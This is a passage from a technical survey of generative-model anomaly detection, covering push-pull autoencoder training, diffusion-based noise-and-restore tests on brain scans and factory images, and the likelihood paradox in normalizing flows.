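If $\alpha$ is 0, the push disappears, leaving a denoising autoencoder that learns only to undo the change. For most benchmarks, the group set $\alpha$ to 2 or 3. If the normal sample lies exactly in the range, even a perfect restoration can't satisfy a margin that large, so the push stays active. Results levelled off at about these values. On a set of heart recordings, every setting from 3 to 6 gave the same score.

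### A second stage inside the latent space

Yamaç and colleagues then apply the same idea to the codes, a step they call nested carving. They freeze the trained encoder and decoder and train a second pair on the codes of normal samples, again with the push-pull loss. A test image passes through the first encoder, the second encoder and decoder, and finally the first decoder. The second pair should leave normal codes unchanged and move other codes towards normal ones.

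With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, the main steps of their MNIST experiment gave these results:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline, code of two numbers | 0.866 |
| Code of nine numbers | 0.893 |
| With push-pull training | 0.897 |
| With a second stage | 0.909 |
| With a penalty that favours sparse codes | 0.928 |
| With parts of the training images masked | 0.929 |

The longer code accounts for 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063, although it does not narrow the range. Push-pull training in the first stage adds 0.004, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.008 between runs of the plain network. It matters more in the second stage. A second stage trained only to reconstruct codes left the AUC at 0.893, because it could copy them.

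The two stages catch different anomalies, as the digits 8 and 1 illustrate. Here Yamaç and colleagues combined the image error with their second score, the change in the code, and set the thresholds so that together they flagged about 5 per cent of normal images.

The first stage can't reproduce most of the features that distinguish an 8 from the normal digits. Its encoder discards them, leaving a code that resembles that of a 5. The reproduction is then far from the image, so the 8 can be detected from the image error. The second stage receives a code that already looks normal, so it changes little. It flagged only 12.4 per cent of the 8s, and fewer than 1 per cent of the 8s that the detector caught would have been missed without it.

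A 1 passes through the first stage almost intact, because the network can build that shape from 4s, 5s and 7s. Its code still describes a 1, so the second stage corrects it, often by moving it towards the code of a 7. A thin 7 differs from a 1 in few pixels, so the image error stays small, but the change in the code is large. Without measuring that change, the detector would have missed about 81 per cent of the 1s it caught. The two measures together still missed 40 per cent of all the 1s.

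Much of the benefit of nesting may come from the digit 1. When Yamaç and colleagues used seven normal digits and 1 was among the anomalies, the second stage raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.816. When 1 was one of five normal digits, the second stage raised it only from 0.921 to 0.922. The best combination also depends on the task, since the sparsity penalty, which was so useful with 4, 5 and 7, lowered the AUC in the seven-digit test from 0.816 to 0.782.

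The group also tested the method on Arrhythmia, a set of 452 patient records with 274 measurements each. They flagged the 15 per cent of test records with the highest anomaly scores and calculated F1, which combines the share of flagged records that are anomalies with the share of anomalies caught. The full method's F1 was 70.8 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for the best earlier method.

The paper's plain autoencoder, however, already scored 60.8, so the fairer comparison is the full method's gain of 10 points over the same network. That gain was also measured on few patients. The reported averages are consistent with a test set of only 13 anomalies, of which the plain autoencoder would have caught 7.9 on average and the full method 9.2.

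### What the altered samples cover

If the push term is at most $\varepsilon$ for an altered sample, the definition of the loss guarantees that

$$d(\tilde x, f(\tilde x)) \ge \alpha\, d(\tilde x, x) - \varepsilon.$$

The network can't reproduce that sample closely. But the guarantee applies only to the alterations used in training, as Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge. To remove join blindness, the alterations would have to cover all the space between the different kinds of normal data. In the MNIST experiment they were random noise, and adding noise to a 4 will practically never produce a clean 9. Both measures missed 87 per cent of the 9s. The group attributes this to the use of pixel distance, since 9s are close to normal digits on that measure, but it may also have contributed that none of the altered samples resembled a 9.

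An experiment with photographs gives some reason to expect wider benefits. The group trained on sharp photographs and altered them with blur, sensor noise, resizing and JPEG compression, but never with rain or underwater haze. Push-pull training raised the average AUC from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater pictures. But the sharp photographs in these tests came from a different collection, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the collections.

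The tests with blurred video frames avoid this problem because each blurred frame has a sharp counterpart of the same scene. The AUC rose from 0.572 to 0.999 for the strongest blur but fell from 0.727 to 0.608 for the weakest, even though the training alterations included blur.

Narrowing the range also reduced fidelity somewhat. The mean squared error on the sharp frames rose about ninetyfold, but it had been tiny before. The typical error was still under 1 per cent of the full range of pixel values, so coverage remained good. The added error could matter more in an inspection task that depends on very faint defects.

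### How far this is still normal-only training

None of these methods trains on a real anomaly, so they all meet the formal condition that the contamination share $\eta$ is zero. Information about anomalies can still enter through the substitutes. Yamaç and colleagues shuffled patches and colour channels in the small photographs, shuffled measurements in the heart records and blurred the large photographs. Each choice is a guess about how anomalies will differ from normal samples. A bad guess can turn one normal sample into another, in which case the push trains the network to fail on normal data.

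Pourreza, Mohammadi and colleagues (2020), in *G2D*, go further and drop the reproduction test. They train a GAN on normal data, save the generator at several points before training ends, and treat the saved versions' outputs as anomalies. They then train an ordinary classifier to separate these images from the normal ones. The early outputs look nothing like normal data. Pourreza and colleagues expect the later ones to lie near the boundary because they have a similar texture but the wrong content.

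The method is described as trained only on normal samples, which is true of the real data. But the classifier's boundary depends on the samples a half-trained generator happens to produce. A real anomaly that looks nothing like those generated samples could fall on either side of the boundary.

OCGAN and the normalized autoencoder rely less on such guesses because they search for faults in the model's own range. Which faults they miss depends on the search, as the results from the poor starting point showed.

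Real anomalies outside the training set can also affect the result if researchers use them to choose between versions of a model. For their standard benchmarks, including Arrhythmia, Yamaç and colleagues checked the network every 20 training steps and kept the version that did best on a validation set containing anomalies. They also used validation data to choose $\alpha$. A factory with no recorded defects couldn't select a version this way, and its results might be worse than the published ones.

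Yoon and colleagues tuned their settings on a different kind of anomaly, using plain grey images for the digit experiments and digits for the photograph experiments. A factory could do the same, since grey images are easy to make, but settings that exclude a grey image may not exclude a scratch. Perera and colleagues kept the network with the lowest reconstruction error on unseen normal images. This follows normal-only training most strictly, but it doesn't test whether the network's range excludes anomalies.

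## The view that a sample should be noised and restored instead of searched for

The repairs in the previous section limit what a model can produce. With a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise, a detector can instead limit what the model receives. The detector adds enough random noise to a sample to hide an anomaly, but not enough to hide the general outline. The model, trained on normal data, then removes the noise. The detector treats any part of the original sample that is not restored as abnormal.

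### How the test works

During training, the model takes a normal sample $x_0$, picks a random step $t$, usually from 1 to 1,000, and adds noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, one per pixel, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates $\epsilon$. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise at each step.

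The test uses only part of this process:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ below the maximum.
2. Add that much noise to the test sample, using the formula above.
3. Let the network remove the noise step by step, from $t^*$ down to 0.
4. Subtract the result from the sample and use the squared residual as the anomaly score.

*Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) still follows these steps for microscope images of cells.

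This test uses a noised copy of the sample in place of the latent code that AnoGAN has to search for. The noising formula gives this copy in one calculation. The network then only runs forwards, so there are no gradients to compute and no starting code to choose.

Noising and restoring the sample also changes the reasoning behind the test. The older test depends on whether the generator can produce the sample from any code. A diffusion model starts from as many random numbers as the image has pixels, and some versions can run in reverse to find the noise that leads back to a given image. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) points out that this exact inversion preserves the anomaly, so an anomaly may also have a code. The new test relies on random noise to hide the anomaly, so searching for the noise that best reproduces the sample would defeat it.

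### One scan at three noise levels

In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) compare the noise to the bottleneck of an autoencoder, but the user can change the amount of noise after training. The user still has to choose how much to add.

A simplified scan with two independent measurements shows the difficulty. One describes a fold of the brain and the other the brightness of a small patch. Both average 0 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 2 for the fold and 0.5 for the patch. The scan being tested has a value of 3 for both. The fold is therefore 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is ordinary, and the patch, which is a tumour, is 6 standard deviations away.

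If a measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ in healthy scans, an ideal diffusion model restores, on average, this share of its value:

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$$

The table uses a common 1,000-step noise schedule, in which the variance of the noise added at each step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

| Noise level | Weight of scan | Weight of noise | Fold restored | Patch restored | Fold residual | Patch residual |
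|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At level 50, most of the tumour survives, and its residual of 0.3 could easily be lost among a real network's errors. At level 250, the tumour's residual is about four times the fold's. At level 750, almost nothing of the scan is left, so the model produces a different healthy brain. A healthy person with the same fold would also have a large residual.

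The middle noise level works because healthy scans vary much less in the patch than in the fold. If they varied equally in both, the model would restore the same share of each at every noise level.

### AnoDDPM and the choice of noise

In *AnoDDPM* (2022), Wyatt, Leach and colleagues at Durham University applied the test to brain scans. They trained a diffusion model on scans of 100 healthy people and tested it on 22 people with brain tumours, using four slices from each scan.

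Gaussian noise worked badly. It affects coarse and fine patterns equally, but most of the contrast in natural images is in the coarse patterns, so they remain visible through moderate noise. A large tumour is a coarse pattern, so the model restored it along with the brain. More noise hid the tumour but also changed the anatomy, and at level 750 the model produced a completely different image.

The group replaced Gaussian noise with simplex noise, which forms smooth patches of light and dark. They combined patches of six sizes so that the noise would disturb coarse patterns too. The table gives the AUC for individual pixels and the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the flagged region and the true tumour, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect outline has a Dice score of 1.

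| Method | Dice | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 0.383 | 0.863 |
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 0.009 | 0.601 |
| Context encoder, which refills the centre of an image | 0.252 | 0.707 |
| f-AnoGAN, a faster AnoGAN with an encoder | 0.128 | 0.789 |

The choice of noise mattered far more here than the choice between a diffusion model and a GAN. The comparison with the other methods is rough, because they worked on smaller images or only part of the image. Wyatt and colleagues also chose noise level 250 by trying different levels on the tumour dataset itself. The best level differed greatly between two patients who both had large tumours, so a hospital couldn't set it from tumour size alone.

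*Patch2Loc* (2025) objects that the derivation of diffusion models assumes Gaussian noise and may not apply to simplex noise, although the network can still learn to remove it. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), simplex noise restored healthy images much less accurately than Gaussian noise and left visible artefacts, yet it gave the best detection, with an AUC of 0.708. Graham and colleagues found that simplex noise made detection worse when the task was to recognise images from an entirely different source.

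### Combining a hundred noise levels

Graham and colleagues use 100 noise levels, spread evenly from light noise to pure noise, so that they don't have to choose one. They measure the difference between the sample and each of its 100 restorations in two ways, by squared pixel differences and by LPIPS, which compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images. This gives 200 numbers per sample.

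Heavy noise always causes larger differences than light noise, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. For each level and measure, the group therefore subtracts the average for unseen normal images and divides by their standard deviation. The anomaly score is the average of the 200 results.

They tested the method on 15 pairs of datasets, with one as the normal data and the other as the anomalies. Their results make it possible to separate the effect of the noise levels from that of the second measure:

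| Version | Average AUC, 15 pairs | AUC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Level 250 only, squared differences | 0.668 | 0.378 |
| 100 levels, squared differences | 0.717 | 0.402 |
| 100 levels, squared differences and LPIPS | 0.795 | 0.979 |

Using 100 noise levels raised the average by 0.049, and adding LPIPS raised it by another 0.078. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, nearly all of the improvement came from LPIPS. Better restoration helped little there until the detector also had a suitable way to measure the difference between a sample and its restoration.

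The averages include eight pairs in which the anomalies were mirrored or upside-down copies of the normal images. The full method scored only 0.505 on mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs, but mirroring a photograph of a car hardly makes it abnormal.

The restorations also show which noise levels are informative. A model trained on house numbers produced recognisable restorations of other house numbers up to about level 500 or 600. Restorations of other kinds of image began to differ from the originals at level 100 and barely resembled them by level 400. Above level 700, the model mostly generated new images, whatever the input. Graham and colleagues found that no single level worked well for every pair of datasets.

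On medical images, the AUC was at least 0.993 when each of six kinds of scan was treated in turn as normal and the other five as anomalies. But telling a chest X-ray from a hand X-ray is much easier than finding a lesion. The method is also slow, even without a latent search, because 100 restorations take 5,050 runs of the network per image. Using 25 restorations reduces this to 1,225 runs and lowers the average AUC by only about 0.006.

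### Masking and refilling

Noise weakens an anomaly everywhere but removes it completely nowhere. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, instead erase parts of the image and let the diffusion model fill them in:

1. Divide the image into an 8 by 8 checkerboard and erase half of the squares.
2. Fill the erased squares with pure noise and let the model remove it step by step. After each step, replace the visible squares with the original ones, noised to the same level, so that the new content has to fit them.
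3. Measure the difference between the original and the refilled image with LPIPS.
4. Repeat this ten times, switching the erased and visible squares each time, and use the median difference as the score.

The method averaged an AUC of 0.907 over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 0.658 for AnoGAN and 0.651 for an autoencoder. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, it reached 0.992. It did much worse, with an AUC of 0.607, when the anomalies came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other kinds of object. When house numbers were the normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs were the anomalies, the autoencoder did better, with 0.981 against the method's 0.914.

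Masking involves the same tradeoff as adding noise. A mask that is too small leaves too much of the anomaly visible, while one that is too large may leave the model too little of the image to restore the rest correctly. Liu and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and used handwritten Japanese characters as anomalies. A checkerboard mask gave an AUC of 0.984, but erasing one large square in the centre lowered it to below 0.5.

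They also replaced masking with noise at level 500, keeping the ten repetitions and LPIPS. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.992 to 0.941 on clothing against digits. Masking therefore worked better, but switching from LPIPS to squared differences reduced the AUC far more, to 0.155 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

For small lesions, the aim is to change only the suspicious region. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026) describes several ways to do this in brain scans. Patched diffusion noises one patch at a time and uses the surrounding anatomy as a guide. THOR estimates where the anomaly is during restoration and repeatedly copies the presumed healthy regions back from the original. *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (Wan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that AutoDDPM first finds candidate regions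 and then refills them so that they blend in. All three methods preserve more normal detail, but THOR and AutoDDPM can leave an anomaly in place if their first estimate misses it.

A single restoration can be wrong, so *VariaFlow* (2026) restores each masked brain scan several times. It compares the scan with the median restoration and lowers the anomaly score where the restorations differ from one another. Healthy anatomy probably varies in those places, so a difference between the scan and the median is weaker evidence of disease.

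### How normal the restorations are

The test assumes that the restoration shows what the sample would look like without the anomaly. Researchers rarely have an anomaly-free image of the same patient to compare it with, so a restoration can look convincing and still be wrong.

Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, proposed three measures of restoration quality. The first is how closely a model reproduces unseen healthy scans. The second is how closely its restorations of diseased scans, taken as a group, resemble healthy scans. The third rewards models for changing lesions and leaving healthy tissue alone. If $S_H$ is the similarity between scan and restoration in healthy regions and $S_A$ the similarity in lesions, it is essentially

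$$\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{S_H} + \dfrac{1}{S_H - S_A}}.$$

With $S_H = 0.9$ and $S_A = 0.4$, the result is 0.64. A model that copies the whole scan gets zero because its $S_H$ and $S_A$ are equal.

Bercea's group trained various models on healthy brain scans and tested them on 171 abnormalities. They counted an abnormality as detected if a model flagged at least a tenth of the pixels in the box an expert had drawn around it. A plain autoencoder detected 25, AnoDDPM detected 114 with Gaussian noise and 133 with simplex noise, patched diffusion detected 153, and AutoDDPM, which the group had developed, detected 159. AutoDDPM's average F1, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 0.42.

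Models that scored higher on the three measures together tended to be better at detection. Some of this agreement is built in, because the third measure and a residual-based detection test both reward a large change inside a lesion. The third measure also doesn't show whether healthy-looking tissue replaced the lesion.

The agreement did not hold within groups of models. Among the five worst, better restoration went with worse detection. Among the five best, the models whose restorations were closer to healthy scans detected regions that overlapped less with large strokes. Bercea and colleagues suspect this is because experts often outline the whole affected region, including healthy tissue that a good model leaves unchanged.

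Sixteen radiologists also rated healthy scans and restorations from five methods, without knowing which was which. They rated the real scans only slightly higher for realism than the restorations. Restorations from AutoDDPM often passed as real but could still contain disease, and Bercea and colleagues concluded that AutoDDPM needed to improve at making them healthy, especially where the original had a large lesion.

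*Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) describes a more direct check. The researchers add an artificial anomaly to a healthy scan and compare the model's restoration with the original scan. This tests the assumption itself, but only for anomalies that researchers can simulate.

### How much of a defect survives

Zhang did a similar experiment with factory products and followed the anomaly through each step of the restoration. Let $a_k$ be the share of the anomaly still present at step $k$, and $\ell_k$ the share left in the network's current estimate of the clean image. If the model adds no fresh noise along the way, then

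$$a_{k+1} = \rho_k\,a_k + (1-\rho_k)\,\ell_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the noise schedule. Suppose $\rho_k$ is 0.5 and the network's estimate contains no trace of the defect. Half of the defect still passes to the next step, because each step moves the image only part of the way towards the estimate.

The network then has to process an image with a faint defect and less noise, which is unlike its training data. In DeCo-Diff, a diffusion detector that starts from the test image, the network's estimate kept 34 per cent of the defect present at the first step but 95 per cent at the fifth. By the end, a median of 58 per cent of each artificial defect remained, and about 79 per cent of each real one. The figure for real defects is less certain because Zhang had no undamaged photographs of the same products and used the most similar normal photographs instead.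 Another detector, GLAD, starts from a heavily noised image and kept only about 23 per cent of the artificial defects.

When DeCo-Diff restored images in one step instead of five, the share of artificial defects that survived fell from 58 to 34 per cent, but it also lost more normal detail. Zhang measured detection by average precision, which summarises the share of flagged pixels that are truly defective across all thresholds. Average precision fell by about 0.22 for carpet and leather, where fine texture matters, and rose by 0.03 for metal grids.

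Zhang then gave the model the true outline of each defect and had it regenerate only that area from heavy noise. The dilemma remained even with this information, which no real detector has. The average rose by only 0.018, with a gain of 0.201 for transistors and a loss of 0.097 for bottles.

SurvAD, Zhang's own detector, trains DeCo-Diff further on images like those it processes during restoration. SurvAD then uses a second network, trained on artificial defects, to compare the sample, restoration and residual. Average precision rose from 0.768 to 0.786 with the further training, and to 0.807 when the second network was added. The second network improves detection without making the restoration more normal.

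### Whether better generation has brought better detection

Diffusion models produce much sharper images than autoencoders, but their advantage in detection is smaller and less consistent. Wan and colleagues compared methods on whole medical images, with these AUCs:

| Method | Brain MRI | Breast ultrasound | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.826 | 0.861 | 0.564 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.851 | 0.867 | 0.747 |
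| AnoDDPM | 0.827 | 0.868 | 0.412 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.856 | 0.892 | 0.694 |
| THOR, simplex noise | 0.861 | 0.899 | 0.753 |

AnoDDPM was no better than the autoencoder on brain scans and worse than guessing on chest X-rays. THOR, which protects healthy regions, did better on all three datasets, but beat f-AnoGAN by no more than 0.01 on two. Wan and colleagues ran these methods for comparison with their own, so better tuning might change the figures.

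*The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) compared diffusion models with a simple autoencoder trained to remove noise. *A Survey of Emerging Applications of Diffusion Probabilistic Models in MRI* (2023) reports that the diffusion models removed anomalies convincingly and produced sharp images, but the autoencoder detected anomalies better when it was trained with coarse, blotchy noise.

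Methods that borrow from diffusion have done better at outlining lesions. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 healthy brains. The best were Disyre, which learns to restore synthetic anomalies, and ANDi, which scores deviations during denoising instead of comparing the scan with a finished restoration. Neither uses the plain test described above, and Frotscher had helped to develop ANDi. Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65 across methods and lesion types, and small and faint lesions were the hardest to find. Training on only 3 per cent of the healthy scans made little difference for most methods, so more normal data is unlikely to solve the problem. Frotscher and colleagues judged none of the methods ready for clinical use.

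Diffusion has a clearer lead in outlining factory defects. On MVTec-AD, SurvAD had an average precision of 0.807, against 0.756 for Dinomaly with a filter called CostFilter-AD, the best method without diffusion in Zhang's comparison. On VisA, another set of product photographs, the two were almost equal, at 0.600 and 0.599. Dinomaly with the filter was better at deciding whether a product had any defect, with AUCs of 0.997 against 0.992 on MVTec-AD and 0.988 against 0.961 on VisA, and it was about seven times faster.

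Some researchers now keep the generator but shorten or drop the restoration. They use flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change to become a normal one. *Flownomaly* (2026) recovers a normal version of the sample in a single step. Chen, Moradi and Paynabar (2026), in *Flow Mismatching*, skip restoration. They mix the sample with noise, compare the change that the network predicts with the change that would lead back to the sample, and treat a large difference as evidence of an anomaly.

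## The view that probability or feature distance is a better criterion

Some detectors test a sample without reproducing it. They either fit a model that gives every sample a probability and flag the improbable ones, or extract features with a network trained on other images and measure how far a sample's features are from those of stored normal samples.

### Scoring a sample by its likelihood

If the normal process hardly ever produces a certain kind of sample, a model of that process should give it a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea for neural networks to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. A GAN can't supply the number, and a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on it. A normalizing flow computes it exactly. (The name has nothing to do with normal data.) A flow is an invertible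 network $f$ that turns a sample $x$ into a code with as many numbers as the sample, and training makes the codes follow a standard bell curve. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density, is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is high when the code lies near the centre of the bell curve. The second measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

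Because a flow is invertible, every possible sample has a code, and running the network backwards from that code reproduces the sample perfectly. Every sample would therefore pass the reproduction test, so a flow can detect anomalies only by the probability it assigns them.

Likelihood detects some anomalies that reproduction misses, such as the point (5, 5) in the diagonal example, which is extremely improbable but lies in the generator's range when codes are unrestricted. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the best possible detector if anomalies are spread uniformly over the space of samples. The best way to tell two known distributions apart is to rank samples by the ratio of their densities. If the density of the anomalies is the same everywhere, this ratio ranks samples exactly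 as likelihood does.

### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow designed for images, on one dataset and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. They reported it in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
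| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model gave a much higher likelihood to house numbers, which it had never trained on, than to animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, which means the density of a house number was higher by a factor of about $2^{3300}$ on average.

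The group found the same pattern with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. The pattern held throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows barely changed it. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

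*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUC of 0.064 for Glow with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies. Reproduction error can have the same trouble with this pair, as it did with Graham and colleagues' autoencoder.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing the statistics of the two datasets. The average images are similar, but pixel values vary less in SVHN, the house-number dataset, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified type of flow, they derive an approximation that predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's weights. It also predicts that moving all of an image's pixels towards mid-grey will raise its likelihood, and in their tests it did.

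The effect occurs even when each sample is a single number. Suppose a working sensor gives readings that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while a sticking sensor has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The faulty readings are on average more probable under the working sensor's density, because they cluster near 0, where that density is highest. A detector that flags improbable readings therefore has an AUC of 0.06, even if it uses the exact density. One that flags readings close to 0 would have an AUC of 0.94, but choosing it requires knowing what the fault looks like.

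### Why a density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more general objection. A density describes how much probability there is per unit of some measurement, so it changes when the unit of measurement is stretched in some places and squeezed in others. If $z$ is an invertible function of $x$, then in one dimension

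$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|dz/dx|}.$$

Suppose a factory makes narrow tubes whose radius $r$ lies between 0 and 1 millimetre, and the density of normal tubes is $2r$. One engineer records the radius. Another records $r^2$, which is proportional to the area of the opening, and a third records $r^4$, which is proportional to the flow of liquid at a fixed pressure. All three have the same information, since each number determines the other two. The density of $r^2$ is $2r/2r = 1$, and the density of $r^4$ is $2r/4r^3 = 1/(2r^2)$.

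| Recorded quantity | Density of a tube with $r = 0.1$ | Density of a tube with $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $r^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $r^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

All three engineers estimated the density correctly, but the first's detector ranks the narrow tube as more abnormal, the second's ranks the tubes equally, and the third's ranks the wide tube as more abnormal.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's results should not depend on the choice of coordinates, because that choice doesn't affect whether a tube is defective. They prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible change of coordinates can give each sample any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, another change can swap the densities of a normal sample and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. Mapping the data to a known distribution such as a bell curve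 therefore doesn't solve the problem.

They also construct an example with coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. Anyone looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels. But the near-black pixels are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger, so their density is about the same as that of the white ones, 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so a detector using the exact density would flag only the grey ones. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another example, in which a change of variables moves the anomalies to where the normal data are densest.

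These proofs show that density alone doesn't guarantee correct detection, but they don't show how often a detector makes mistakes when it uses ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but argue that cameras and image processing transform the data anyway, for reasons unrelated to anomalies.

The same objection partly applies to reproduction. A sample's distance from the generator's range depends on the choice of coordinates, although whether it lies exactly in the range does not. For example, if the data record each tube's radius $r$, tubes with radii of 0.1 and 0.2 millimetres are as far apart as tubes with radii of 0.8 and 0.9. If the data record $r^4$ instead, the second pair is about 160 times as far apart as the first.

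Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density of the normal data by that of a background distribution, which represents possible anomalies. A change of coordinates alters both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If abnormal radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio is 0.2 for the narrow tube and 1.8 for the wide one, whichever quantity an engineer records. This method requires an explicit guess about the anomalies. Järve and colleagues' optimality result also includes such a guess, since anomalies that are uniform in $r$ are not uniform in $r^4$.

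### Competing explanations

Since then, researchers have disputed whether the paradox comes from likelihood itself or from the models that estimate it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes three positions.

According to the first view, a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 standard deviations away (roughly the square root of 3,072). Nalisnick and others therefore proposed a typicality test, which flags samples whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. In the coordinate $r^2$, however, every tube has exactly the average density, so the test flags none of them.

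Others attribute the failures to error in the estimated density. Le Lan and Dinh trace this disagreement to an assumption about whether normal images and anomalies overlap. If they never overlap, the true density of the normal data is zero at every anomaly, so a model that gives an anomaly a high density must be wrong. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is above zero everywhere, since even slight random noise in the images would make it so. Then even a perfect model can give an anomaly a high density, as it does with the sticking sensor.

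The third position is that the likelihood depends mostly on low-level features, such as texture and the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in photographs of dogs and of house numbers.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) ask why a flow never generates the house numbers to which it gives such high densities. They answer that simpler images vary in fewer directions, so the model can concentrate a very small probability in an even smaller volume. Suppose a model of three measurements draws all but one in a million samples from a cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and $10^{-8}$ in the third. The rest come from a distant cluster with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and $10^{-8}$ in the other two. The density at the centre of the distant cluster is 100 times as high, although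 almost no samples come from it.

This also explains why the paradox runs in one direction. More complex images vary in more directions, so a model that gave them a high density would also have to generate them. Kamkari and colleagues' detector accepts a sample only if its likelihood is high and the model's distribution around it varies in many directions. They report that it matches or outperforms the best earlier methods that used the same generative models.

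Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a formula that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. For normal data $P$, anomalies $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$, the gap in average log-likelihood between normal samples and anomalies is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

$D$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is never negative, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. With a perfect model of the working sensor, the first term is 1.81 and the second is 0. The faulty readings have 2.30 less entropy than the working sensor's readings, so the gap is −0.49 and the model assigns the faulty readings higher probability.

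If low entropy is the cause, making the anomalies noisier should make them easier to detect. Kim and Yoon added light random noise to the house numbers but not to the CIFAR-10 images, and the AUC rose from very low to nearly 1. In real use, the anomalies aren't labeled in advance, so their detector compares each sample with stored normal samples, using features from a pretrained network, and adds more noise the less similar they are. It then computes the likelihood as usual.

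This corrected the ranking on ten pairs of datasets. But it worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. The flow then had no information about the image except how much noise the detector chose for it, so comparing features is what detects the anomalies in that version, and the likelihood only reflects the result.

### Where likelihood stands in 2025 and 2026

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five kinds of remedy from 2019 and 2020, including likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity, and criticizes them all for reducing the model to one or a few numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* instead maps a sample back to the noise from which a flow would generate it, and tests whether that noise looks like random draws from a bell curve. In principle, Le Lan and Dinh's result about swapping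 two samples should also apply to this test.

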